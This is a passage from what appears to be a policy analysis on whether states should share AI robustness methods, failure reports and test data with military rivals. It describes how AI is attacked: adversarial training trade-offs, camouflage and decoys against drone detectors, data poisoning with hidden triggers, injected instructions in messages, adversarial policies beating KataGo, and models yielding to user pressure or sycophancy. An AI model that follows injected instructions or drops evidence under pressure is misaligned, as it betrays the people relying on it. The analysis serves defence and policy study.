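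The type of disturbance may explain the difference. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted faults into models' chains of reasoning. Larger models were much better at recovering from arithmetic errors, but size made almost no difference when the fault was unnecessary extra steps, which even small models mostly ignored. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) had users push models to abandon the evidence they were given. Robustness rose and fell as models got larger, and two small Gemma models got every answer wrong when the user appealed to authority.

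These results fit together fairly well if size helps against problems that a model can solve with more knowledge or better reasoning, but not against those that exploit its tendency to go along with people. A larger model can detect a wrong sum because it is better at arithmetic, but it may also detect and follow instructions more readily, wherever they come from. The same explanation would cover the rise in sycophancy, but none of these papers tests it across all the disturbances. If this explanation is right, a larger planning aid would make fewer mistakes when adding up fuel supplies but might still follow an order that an enemy had inserted into an intercepted message.

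### The price of adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network resist deliberate attack. Engineers attack the network while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In the late 2010s, researchers found that image classifiers trained this way usually became less accurate on ordinary pictures.

One explanation was that networks rely on fine details that are helpful on average but easy to alter. Suppose pictures of tanks tend to contain a faint texture from the tracks. A network that uses this texture will find more tanks in ordinary pictures, but an attacker can remove the texture by changing a few pixels. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore the texture, which makes it harder to fool but slightly worse at finding tanks. If this loss of accuracy were unavoidable, a sender could argue that sharing such methods would make a rival's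 weapons slightly worse in ordinary conditions, though harder for an enemy to fool.

Recent image models still show the trade-off. Chiron and colleagues worked with networks that limit how sharply the output can change when the picture changes. For any two pictures x and x′, the network f must satisfy

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where L is the limit. If the network's top score beats the second-best by a margin M, no change to the picture smaller than M / (√2 L) can alter its answer. Halving L therefore doubles the protected distance, as long as the margin stays the same. But a low limit also prevents the network from drawing sharp distinctions between similar pictures, so its margins shrink and it makes more mistakes.

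Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts L after each round of training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy without temperature scaling. They tested it on three datasets of small images. The method gives engineers a principled way to choose a point on the trade-off but does not remove it. The −41.8% correlation among the 63 attack-resistant classifiers also suggests a trade-off, since the more accurate ones tended to withstand gradient attacks less well.

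Adversarial training doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score text, such as those that rank search results or rate a chatbot's answers. They trained these models against several attacks, including swapped words and inserted sentences. Combining methods made the models harder to fool and better at their ordinary tasks. The paper cites earlier research in which similar training made text-generating models less effective, so the result seems to depend on the type of model and the method. A drone's detector is closer to the image classifiers, so adversarial training would be more likely to reduce its accuracy.

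### What a correlation can't tell a sender

Most of this evidence comes from comparing different models, so we can learn little from it about what happens when one state gives a method to another. A model's capability and its TruthfulQA score can rise together because both increase with the amount of computation used in training. TruthfulQA scores correlated at 83% with training computation, slightly more than with capability itself. A rival that buys more chips will get a more capable model and a better TruthfulQA score, but a method for raising the score wouldn't necessarily make the rival's model more capable.

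A low correlation does not guarantee safety either. RMS calibration error is only weakly correlated with accuracy across models, but a method that reduces it could still improve accuracy. A negative correlation does not mean that a method would weaken the rival, because the rival's engineers could try the method, see that their system missed more targets, and go back to the old version.

To measure a method's effect, researchers would have to vary only the method. They could train many copies of one detector design on the same pictures, with the same computing budget, and choose at random which copies get the method. The other copies should get the same amount of extra training, so that the researchers don't mistake the effect of more training for the effect of the method. They would then compare false alarms at the same detection rate, and detections at the same false-alarm rate, because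 otherwise a shift in the threshold could look like a change in the detector.

The number of copies matters because training is partly random. Suppose the detection rate varies between copies trained the same way, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Researchers would then need about 16 copies with the method and 16 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a point. Failing to detect a difference wouldn't prove that the method is harmless, so the sender would have to decide beforehand how large a gain in the rival's performance it could accept and show that the true gain is very probably smaller.

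Chiron and colleagues and Tamber and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect, which is much closer to this design than the comparisons across models are. The two studies found opposite effects on ordinary performance, so a sender couldn't rely on a general rule about robustness methods and would have to test each one on the type of system the rival is likely to use.

Even that would measure only the effect of applying a method as given. Assurance knowledge might also change how a rival's engineers work, such as by showing them which faults to fix first. Measuring this would require a trial that gives many engineering teams the same data and budget, gives a random half of them the assurance material, and compares their detectors several months later. The argument that measuring reliability speeds up development is a prediction about the result of such a trial, which Rabanser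 and colleagues didn't run.

### From chatbots to military sensors

Most of these studies tested chatbots or agents built on them, so their findings apply most directly to similar military systems, such as tools that summarise reports. Some findings apply better than others to a drone's detector.

The findings on calibration should carry over best. The decomposition of the Brier score is algebraic, so it holds for any system that states its confidence, and Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlations for image classifiers as for language models. The finding that larger models are less consistent carries over poorly, because it concerns agents that can approach a task in many ways, whereas a detector given the same image twice will normally return the same answer. The relevant consistency for a detector is whether its answer holds from one video frame to the next as the drone moves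 and the light changes.

Progress in chatbots is also a poor guide to progress in perception. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. These are general-purpose models, though, and a detector trained only to find vehicles may do better at that task.

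Chatbots improved largely because developers could train ever larger models on enormous amounts of public text. There is no comparable public supply of infrared or radar images of tanks, and a small drone can't carry the computers that the largest models need. If scale does improve reliability, it may therefore do so more slowly for models that interpret sensor data than it did for chatbots.

The 97.9% correlation for natural adversarial images is probably the image result most relevant to a detector. It suggests that coping with difficult but natural conditions is almost the same skill as recognising objects in general, which would make methods for handling fog or clutter hard to separate from capability. But it comes from ordinary photographs, mostly of everyday things that nobody was trying to hide. An army could repeat the comparison on its own infrared and radar detectors, but would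 have good reason to keep the results secret.

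## Would sharing robustness methods protect the rival's AI from attack?

An army that uses AI must expect its enemies to try to fool that AI. Robustness methods make the AI harder to fool, so a state that shares them with a rival may lose some of its own protection against that rival.

Suppose the sender keeps its missiles on large trucks, which it moves around and hides under nets and paint. It wants the rival's drones to overlook these launchers, but never to mistake a bus for one, because a strike on a bus could start a war. The same network makes both mistakes, and a method that trains it to tell launchers from buses will usually reduce both.

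### Ways of fooling military AI

Russia has tried both camouflage, which keeps a recognition system from detecting real objects, and decoys, which make it detect false ones. In 2023 it put tyres on the wings of parked aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to attract missiles. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* reports that Russia has been painting zebra stripes on supply trucks since late May 2026, apparently to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones.

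Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If an enemy slips altered pictures into the training data, the network may learn to ignore any vehicle that carries a certain mark but otherwise behave normally. Decision aids are vulnerable to false reports and to text with hidden instructions. NIST, the American standards agency, helped analyse a public contest in which people tried to hijack 13 leading AI models.

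An attacker usually has no copy of the enemy's network, so it develops the attack on another one and hopes it will work on both. It often does, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar clues. If two armies' detectors both associate military trucks with plain green paint, the same stripes may confuse both. A sender that discovers a weakness in its own detector can therefore guess that the rival's has it too. Attacks also need less and less knowledge of their target, according to *GARD*, a summary by the Pentagon research agency DARPA of its programme on deceptive attacks.

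### How the main defences work

Adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network while it learns, protects best against the kinds of attack they thought to include. Because this training requires a supply of attacks, a sender that shares everything needed for it also teaches the rival to attack AI, possibly including the sender's own.

Certified smoothing offers a guarantee. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. A small change to the original picture only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

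r = σ × z(p)

can alter the answer. As before, z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise level σ is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies agree. Then the limit r is 0.32. Spread evenly over a picture of 10,000 pixels, a change of that size alters each pixel by only 0.3% of the brightness range. Paint that covers 400 pixels and changes each by half the range has a size of 10, about 30 times the limit. The guarantee is useful against someone who tampers with image data, but it doesn't cover paint on a truck. More noise raises the limit as long as the copies still agree, but it also makes the truck harder to recognise.

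Input checks look for signs of manipulation before anyone acts on the network's answer. For example, the system can classify a picture and a slightly blurred copy, and refer both to an operator if the answers differ. An attacker who knows about the check may be able to design an attack that passes it.

Combining sensors forces the enemy to fool several at once. Paint may hide a truck's shape from an ordinary camera but does little to hide a hot engine from a thermal one. How well this defence works depends on how the system combines the sensors. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each flag 90% of launchers and 10% of buses, and make their mistakes independently. Paint reduces the ordinary camera's detection of launchers to 20%. Someone has also disguised a bus so that the ordinary camera flags it 90% of the time, while the thermal camera still flags it only 10% of the time.

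| Vehicle | Ordinary camera alone | Both cameras must flag it | Either camera can flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain launcher | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| Painted launcher | 20% | 18% | 92% |
| Plain bus | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Disguised bus | 90% | 9% | 91% |

If both cameras must agree, buses are much safer and the sender's painted launchers are slightly better hidden than with the ordinary camera alone. A sender could recommend that rule to a rival whose drones already carry both cameras. Helping the rival add a thermal camera would be riskier, because the rival could then accept a detection from either camera and find 92% of the painted launchers. Real sensors also share some weaknesses, such as thick smoke, so the true figures would differ from these.

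### Bad weather and deliberate disguise

Sharing methods that make AI robust to natural change, such as snow or unfamiliar terrain, would mostly prevent accidents, while sharing methods that protect it from deliberate attack would mostly reduce the sender's own options in a war. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own AI by attacking it, makes a similar distinction. It notes that significant work has gone into natural changes, but that the risk from deliberate attack on the battlefield remains largely unknown.

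Natural robustness probably gives some protection against crude disguises. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that striped trucks no longer look like the images the AI was trained on. Snow can have the same effect, so a network trained on more varied images may recognize trucks better in both cases.

Better training protects less against an enemy who can search for a disguise that works than against patterns that occur by chance. Suppose 1 in 1,000 possible patterns fools the drone, and better training cuts this to 1 in 10,000. If the drone meets patterns at random, these mistakes fall by 90%. An enemy with a copy of the network can test patterns on a computer, so needing about 10,000 tries on average instead of 1,000 is only a small inconvenience. If each try takes a real truck and a real drone, the same training might be enough to defeat the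 search.

Hardening a detector against disguise can also make accidents more likely. Ukrainian drones hunt trucks on roads that civilians also use. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identified the striped trucks as Ural and KAMAZ models, and civilians drive both makes too. Engineers could defeat the stripes by teaching the detector to ignore colour and pattern, but it would then lose some of the clues that separate an army truck from a civilian one, such as green paint or the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warned of a similar problem with a detector trained on military buses, saying "you wouldn't want it to generalize the detection to school buses". A sender therefore can't assume that every robustness method will at least protect civilians.

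### The Go programs that kept losing

Some of the clearest evidence on how well defences work comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. A robust AI ought to be easy to build for Go, because the best programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only make legal moves.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. Amateurs can still beat the attacker.

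The attack carried over to other programs, but not well. Wang, one of the researchers, reported that it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the attacking program loses to amateurs, so it should not have won any games against either. Human experts who learned the trick could use it to beat several programs consistently, so these figures understate how widespread the weakness was.

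*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions from the attack to the program's training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a new program that used a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the older type caused the weakness.

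| Defence | Games lost to the original attack | Games lost to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The programs had different amounts of time to think, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The new attackers needed only 8% as much computation as the first defence and 26% as much as the second. Most of the new attacks were variants of the ring, which people easily learn to avoid. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

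The nine-round program was harder to beat when it searched for longer. One attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions before each move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. If the same is true of military AI, a planning aid with hours to work would be easier to protect than a drone with a small computer and a few seconds.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that mixes the two types of network. It cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 existing games. But those games came from an attacker trained against a different program, so they provide little evidence of how the design would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. The design also raised the win rate against four versions of KataGo from 54% to 61%, so a sender that shared it would be giving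 the rival a stronger player as well as a more robust one.

The Go results make sharing defences look both less dangerous and less beneficial. The rival's AI would resist known attacks, but probably not new ones. That might suit the state that shared the defences. A militia would probably copy a published attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but a major power could still develop new attacks.

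However, the Go attackers could query the defender's network as often as they liked, whereas a sender may never obtain the rival's latest drone. Without that access, even an imperfect defence could deprive the sender of an attack it was counting on. Cost would not stop a militia that had access. After the equivalent of 500 days of computing on a single graphics chip, one new attacker was winning most of its games against a defender limited to little computation per move.

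In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. A collection of tested attacks could therefore save the rival most of the computation needed to build a defence. It is also the most dangerous thing for the sender to share, since some of the attacks may work on the sender's own AI.

### Outside the laboratory

Many general defences are already public. DARPA started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences against a broader range of attacks than earlier ones addressed. DARPA (2021) announced a public repository that includes Armory, a platform for testing defences against known attacks. According to MeriTalk, GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, cited cryptography as a technology that openness had improved. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*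 (2024) reported that by March 2024 DARPA had also passed technology from GARD to the Pentagon's AI office. A rival's engineers can already download the public tools, so sharing them would add little. Advice on which defences had held up on real weapons would help them much more.

DARPA is trying to find that out through SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks drones and ground vehicles in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI. The work was still getting under way in early 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported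 a $3.9 million contract for it.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the team will have to deal with several sensors at once, including colour and thermal cameras on the drone. DARPA also plans to vary how much information the team gets about its targets, to see how much difference access makes. The results would help a sender judge how much a rival gains from learning about the sender's systems, and how much the sender loses by not knowing the rival's.

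Civilian tests suggest that attacks on AI often work less well on commercial products than in the laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tried published attacks on commercial cars that read road signs. The attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on average in the original papers, but only 6.67% of the time on the cars. Some attacks still worked every time on certain systems. An army could not rely on such an attack without testing it on the enemy's actual equipment.

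The striped trucks in Ukraine are a test in a real war, but neither side has reported the results. Ukraine uses drones such as the American-made Hornet to strike supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The AI may flag a truck, which an operator then selects. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain the AI, after which Russia could change the paint. A truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that it was adapting continuously but would not discuss specifics.

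UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remote operators still fly the drones, and a person can easily see through the stripes. The paint will matter more if drones start choosing their own targets. AI can also see through disguises that fool people. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage, but needs a continuous supply of new battlefield data. Saab, a Swedish arms company, quotes a camouflage researcher who thinks AI is shifting the advantage back to detection. If new pictures and quick retraining decide this contest, a general robustness method would help a rival much less than the pictures would.

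### Exploit the weakness or close it

One reason to keep a weakness secret is to help weapons survive. A state whose launchers can hide doesn't have to fire its missiles early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Sharing a method that exposes the launchers would give both sides more reason to shoot first, so it could make war more likely even while preventing accidents. States invest in both hiding and finding. The Dutch research institute TNO helps the country's defence ministry improve detection while working with 17 European partners on materials to prevent it, according to TNO's *ACROSS*.

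A secret weakness may be less useful than it seems, though. The tests on cars suggest that an attack that fools the sender's own detector may not fool the rival's. The rival may also remove the weakness by accident when it retrains the network. And the secret is useful only if there is a war, but leaving the weakness unfixed is dangerous in peacetime too.

That danger comes partly from third parties. The Debrief's *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program to Combat Adversaries* notes that the same kind of deception that hides a vehicle can make a system mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy target. Suppose a militia alters a ferry so that a rival's drone identifies it as a warship. The drone sinks the ferry, and the ferry's owner retaliates against the rival, which believes it hit a military target. A militia that wants to start a war has easier methods, such as firing a rocket across a border. Such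 deception is more worrying for an early-warning system or a decision aid, where a few false inputs could mislead a whole headquarters, than for a drone whose operator looks at the picture before approving a strike.

A sender could therefore help the rival stop seeing threats that aren't there, without helping it find things that are hidden. It could recommend that two sensors agree before an attack, that engineers check where their training data came from, and that a person look at any picture on which the AI's answers conflict. This would make the sender's own decoys less effective, because a rival that is harder to fool with a disguised ferry is also harder to fool with a decoy launcher. But the sender's real launchers could stay hidden. The sender should be much more careful about sharing collections of attacks or methods for seeing through camouflage.

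States face a similar choice when they find a software flaw that would let them hack a rival. But software allows a stronger kind of defence. Engineers can use AI to write a mathematical proof that a program is free of a certain kind of flaw, such as memory errors, and a computer can check the proof. Within the limits of the proof, a new attacker can't do what the Go attackers did and find a way round the defence.

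Proofs that software has no memory errors protect anyone who uses it, including a rival's drone makers and the sender's own hospitals. They leave the sender fewer ways to hack the drones, but they don't help the drones recognise launchers. Such proofs are possible because engineers can define a memory error exactly, which nobody can do for the appearance of a launcher under a net. A drone with proven software could therefore still be fooled by a coat of paint.

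## Do reports of how a system fails tell an enemy how to defeat it?

An enemy that wants to fool a drone with paint has to find out which paint works, and it may be able to learn this from a test report. Suppose testers write that the drone's detection rate falls by half when vehicles park under netting at low sun. Soldiers who rely on the drone need that warning, because at dawn it may miss most of the tanks in front of them, but an enemy who reads it also learns where and when to park its vehicles.

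Testers can't avoid describing how a weapon fails. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes adequate testing as identifying where in its operating envelope a weapon performs well and where it has deficiencies, so that engineers can fix them before anyone uses it in combat. Until the engineers finish, the test results accurately describe weaknesses the weapon still has.

### From a finding to a countermeasure

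The enemy first has to steal the report or find it published. Its analysts then have to work out whether the drones overhead are the version the testers tried. They can check by leaving out some old trucks at dawn, half of them under nets, and counting which ones the drones attack. If the netted trucks survive more often, commanders can issue nets to every unit and move its halts to the first and last hours of daylight. Someone also has to keep checking that these measures work, because the drone's engineers may retrain the network.

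The enemy can gain a lot from such a report. If the drone normally finds 90% of vehicles on each pass, and the passes are independent, a missile launcher has a 1% chance of escaping two passes. If the trick cuts the detection rate to 45%, that chance rises to about 30%. The enemy might have discovered the trick without the report, but only after trying many others and losing launchers in some of those trials.

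A finding is more dangerous if an enemy can create or predict the condition it describes. An enemy can put up nets and knows when the sun will be low, but it can't arrange for dust to settle on the drone's lens. A report that dust halves the detection rate would be as valuable to the drone's operators as one about nets or low sun, but of little use to an enemy.

### Eight Marines and a robot

An enemy with enough access to a system may not need a report to learn how to defeat it. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a trial from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book on military AI by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing sensors to warn soldiers in cities when someone approached. A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that its AI could learn to recognise people.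 On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without it detecting them.

All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and another two crept up under a cardboard box. Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalled, "You could hear them giggling the whole time." One man carried a fir tree towards the robot as a disguise.

The Marines had no list of the system's failures and no copy of its network. But they had supplied its training data themselves, so they knew that nobody had somersaulted during those six days. A description of the training data can therefore be as revealing as a report of failures, even though it looks like routine paperwork.

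They also had advantages that an enemy would lack. They knew where the robot was, and they risked nothing by failing, whereas a soldier who somersaults towards a defended position in a war may get only one attempt. A human sentry would also have heard them giggling. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial did not show what AI could do by 2023, though he expects opponents to keep finding cases that a system can't handle.

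### What investigators published about the Patriot

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot classified targets by programmed rules rather than machine learning, but the investigators had to decide how much to reveal, as they would for a machine-learning failure.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the Tornado an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, and they fired when it did not answer. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's IFF had failed and that the Patriot used wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles.

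Caplin did not list the speeds and angles of approach that made the Patriot's computer classify an aircraft as a missile. Allied pilots could have used those numbers to avoid being mistaken for missiles, but an enemy could have used them to build cheap decoys that met the criteria and made the batteries waste their interceptors.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, kept its full report classified but published a frank summary. The board found that American identification friend-or-foe (IFF) systems had "performed very poorly", that Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars, and that operators had learned to trust software that worked largely automatically. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy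 missile, even a very rare mistake was likely to happen.

The panel's recommendations included safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor protects pilots without revealing much about the Patriot, because pilots need to know only where to fly. An enemy who learned of the corridor might use it too, but commanders can move it much faster than engineers can rewrite software.

Withholding the technical details did not stop outsiders from looking for them. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, MIT professor Postol proposed that when two similar radars tracked the same object, a battery could register a second, false target. He called this a guess, and an enemy without a Patriot would also have had trouble confirming it, so partial secrecy can still leave an enemy unsure which explanation to act on.

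The case also shows that a warning may achieve little. Training exercises had exposed IFF's poor performance many times before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A rival that receives a warning from abroad may be no quicker to act on it.

### Three levels of detail

A sender can describe the same failure in more or less detail, as in these versions of the netting example.

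| Level of detail | Example | Use to the recipient | Use to the sender's enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All learned systems | Detectors do worse on pictures unlike those they learned from | Low, because its engineers already know | Low |
| One type of system | Drones with daylight cameras tend to miss netted vehicles when shadows are long | High, if it flies similar drones | Moderate |
| One fielded version | Version 4 finds 45% of netted vehicles when the sun is below 10 degrees | Little more than the type-level warning | High, until the flaw is gone |

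A warning about a type of system is usually the best compromise, because it alerts the recipient to a problem that its own drones may have without giving the sender's exact results. The sender can reveal even less by phrasing the warning as an instruction, such as "test your detector on netted vehicles in long shadows". The recipient may suspect that the sender's drone failed this test, but won't know how badly or whether engineers have since fixed the problem. The sender can also hide the instruction in a longer list that includes conditions its drone handles well.

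As with robustness methods, a sender risks less by helping a rival avoid false alarms than by helping it avoid missed targets. A rival that checks whether its own air defences can mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did, is less likely to shoot down an airliner or one of the sender's patrol planes. In combat, the rival gains mainly by wasting fewer interceptors.

A sender's spies may also discover a fault in the rival's weapon. A detailed warning would then be very useful to the rival and would expose none of the sender's weapons, but it would reveal how closely the sender has been watching, and the rival might cut off the source of the information.

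### What the Pentagon now withholds

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, already publishes some results and classifies others. Its report for 2025 describes a trial in which the Navy launched seven LRASM anti-ship missiles at a moving target. It says the Navy has so far tested the weapon only in benign weather and threat conditions, but the assessment of the missile's performance is in a classified report. The public report therefore shows where the Navy lacks evidence, which is less useful to an enemy than knowing where the missile fails.

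Some public findings have been more specific. In the Pentagon test report released in January 2023, soldiers testing the Army's IVAS goggles complained that the goggles worked poorly in low light and made it hard to tell friend from foe, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). That version was already due for replacement, so an enemy could not count on facing it in battle.

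With the 2023 report, DOT&E also ended a brief experiment with issuing one version for the public and a fuller one for Congress and the Pentagon. Congress had amended the law in 2022. Under the U.S. Code, if the office submits its annual report in restricted form, it must also give Congress a version that needs no safeguarding.

The Pentagon has since become more secretive. In July 2026 it blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, the first time in two decades it had restricted one of these reviews, according to *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group POGO. On 30 July, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its own annual reports. Readers now officially need a military access card, but POGO found in August that many of the files still opened for anyone with the address, and it posted copies.

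The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to turn scattered public facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* Facts that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. A contract notice might show that a drone was trained only on pictures taken in summer, a newspaper might report that the army is sending the drone to the Arctic, and a test report might show that it performs worse in unfamiliar terrain. An analyst who put these facts together would have a good idea of when to attack, and AI makes it easy to search thousands of pages for such combinations.

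Rivals had up to 25 years to copy the old reports, so removing them now protects very little, though restricting new ones would protect more. Embarrassment can also motivate secrecy. Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the reason for keeping one earlier report off the website was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports restored, because the law already let the office put sensitive details in a classified version.

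A state that stops looking for failures has fewer findings to hide or share. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported GAO's finding that staff cuts at the testing office had let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* adds that companies own much of the technology and that the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor its performance. The Pentagon might then have to negotiate with a contractor before it could warn even its own soldiers about a failure.

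### Publishing after the repair

Software engineers have a well-established way of sharing dangerous findings. Someone who discovers a flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes the details after the maker releases a fix. Many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maker can't delay forever. Publication helps other programmers avoid the same mistake, and once the fix is out, attackers can use the details only against people who haven't installed it.

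This can work for weapons with ordinary software. In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 Americans. A year later, GAO published the cause, as The Register (2004) recounts. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but stored one tenth as a slightly wrong number. The error grew as the computer ran, and after 100 hours it reached about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

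Programmers could correct that calculation and check that the error had gone. By the time GAO published its account, the Army had new software, and an enemy could not exploit the old flaw against any battery that used the new version. An enemy who had known of the flaw earlier would still have had to work out which batteries had been operating for days.

Engineers who retrain a network can't be nearly as sure that they have removed a flaw. They might add thousands of pictures of netted vehicles at low sun and see the detection rate recover from 45% to 85%. But if the network had been recognising vehicles partly by the shadows beneath them, it might still miss a tank in a shallow pit, where the shadow looks different. An enemy who read about the original flaw would know to try variations like this. After KataGo's developer trained the Go program against a known attack, variations of that attack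 could still beat it.

A sender could therefore hold the finding back after a successful retest and give it to a team of attackers. It would publish only if they spent months trying to make the retrained network repeat the mistake in some other way and failed. Even that would not prove that the flaw was gone. A stricter sender could wait until it retires the drone, but the rival's drones might have the same flaw, and people could die in accidents that an earlier warning would have prevented.

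Both dangers would matter less if findings went out of date quickly, as they may when a network changes every few weeks. How long a finding stays useful depends on the cause of the failure. If the drone misses netted vehicles because it learned from too few pictures of them, new pictures may solve the problem. If its camera can't pick up enough contrast when the sun is low, the weakness will probably last as long as the camera. Military equipment can take years to improve. DOT&E has recommended since its 2021 report that the Navy pay for better imitations of enemy threats for testing SEWIP, a system that detects and jams anti-ship missiles, and several of the most demanding threats are still missing from the tests.

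Rivals will also find many failures on their own. The Marines found one in a day using a cardboard box, so telling a competent army that detectors struggle with unusual movement gives away almost nothing, but it also helps that army very little. Failures that take years of testing to find are much more valuable to the recipient, but the sender's enemies are also least likely to know about them.

The sender has good reason to keep such a finding secret if it concerns missed targets. It can share more about false alarms, especially those that an enemy would struggle to cause on purpose. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's IFF probably lost power without the crew noticing, while the Patriot battery was operating on its own. A rival could test its own air defences against that combination without learning how to shoot down a Tornado or evade a Patriot.

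## Can test data and simulators be shared without becoming training material?

A rival's engineers can learn from a warning what to test for, but they also need test material, such as labelled pictures of vehicles or an air combat simulator. This material is the hardest kind of assurance knowledge to separate from capability knowledge, because engineers can use it to improve a system as easily as to judge one.

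Suppose the sender gives the rival 10,000 pictures, each with a label such as "tank" or "bus". To test a detector, engineers run it on each picture, compare its answer with the label and count the mistakes. To train it, they also use a program that adjusts the detector's parameters to make each mistake less likely. Both processes can use the same files, and the sender can't see which one the rival is doing.

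### How armies collect signatures

A signature library is a collection of measurements of how military objects appear to radar, infrared, acoustic or visual sensors. Radar signatures are especially laborious to collect. Most of the public ones come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds up a picture as an aircraft flies past and works at night and through cloud. Nobody can measure every version of a vehicle's radar image, because it changes with the viewing angle, the sensor, the ground beneath the vehicle and movable parts such as the turret, as Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*.

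Some researchers use scale models instead of real vehicles. A dataset from Balleri, at Cranfield University in Britain, contains radar images of model Soviet armoured vehicles, about 1.6 metres long, taken as the models turned on a turntable. The university keeps the files under permanent embargo.

Flying a radar over real vehicles takes much more work. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how China's National University of Defense Technology did this with 40 types of civilian vehicle. Eight people spent six months collecting the images, and 16 more spent about four months labelling and checking them. That is about nine person-years, not counting the planning. The team could hire its cars and trucks, but an army that wants the same kind of images of an enemy's newest tank has to obtain the tank first.

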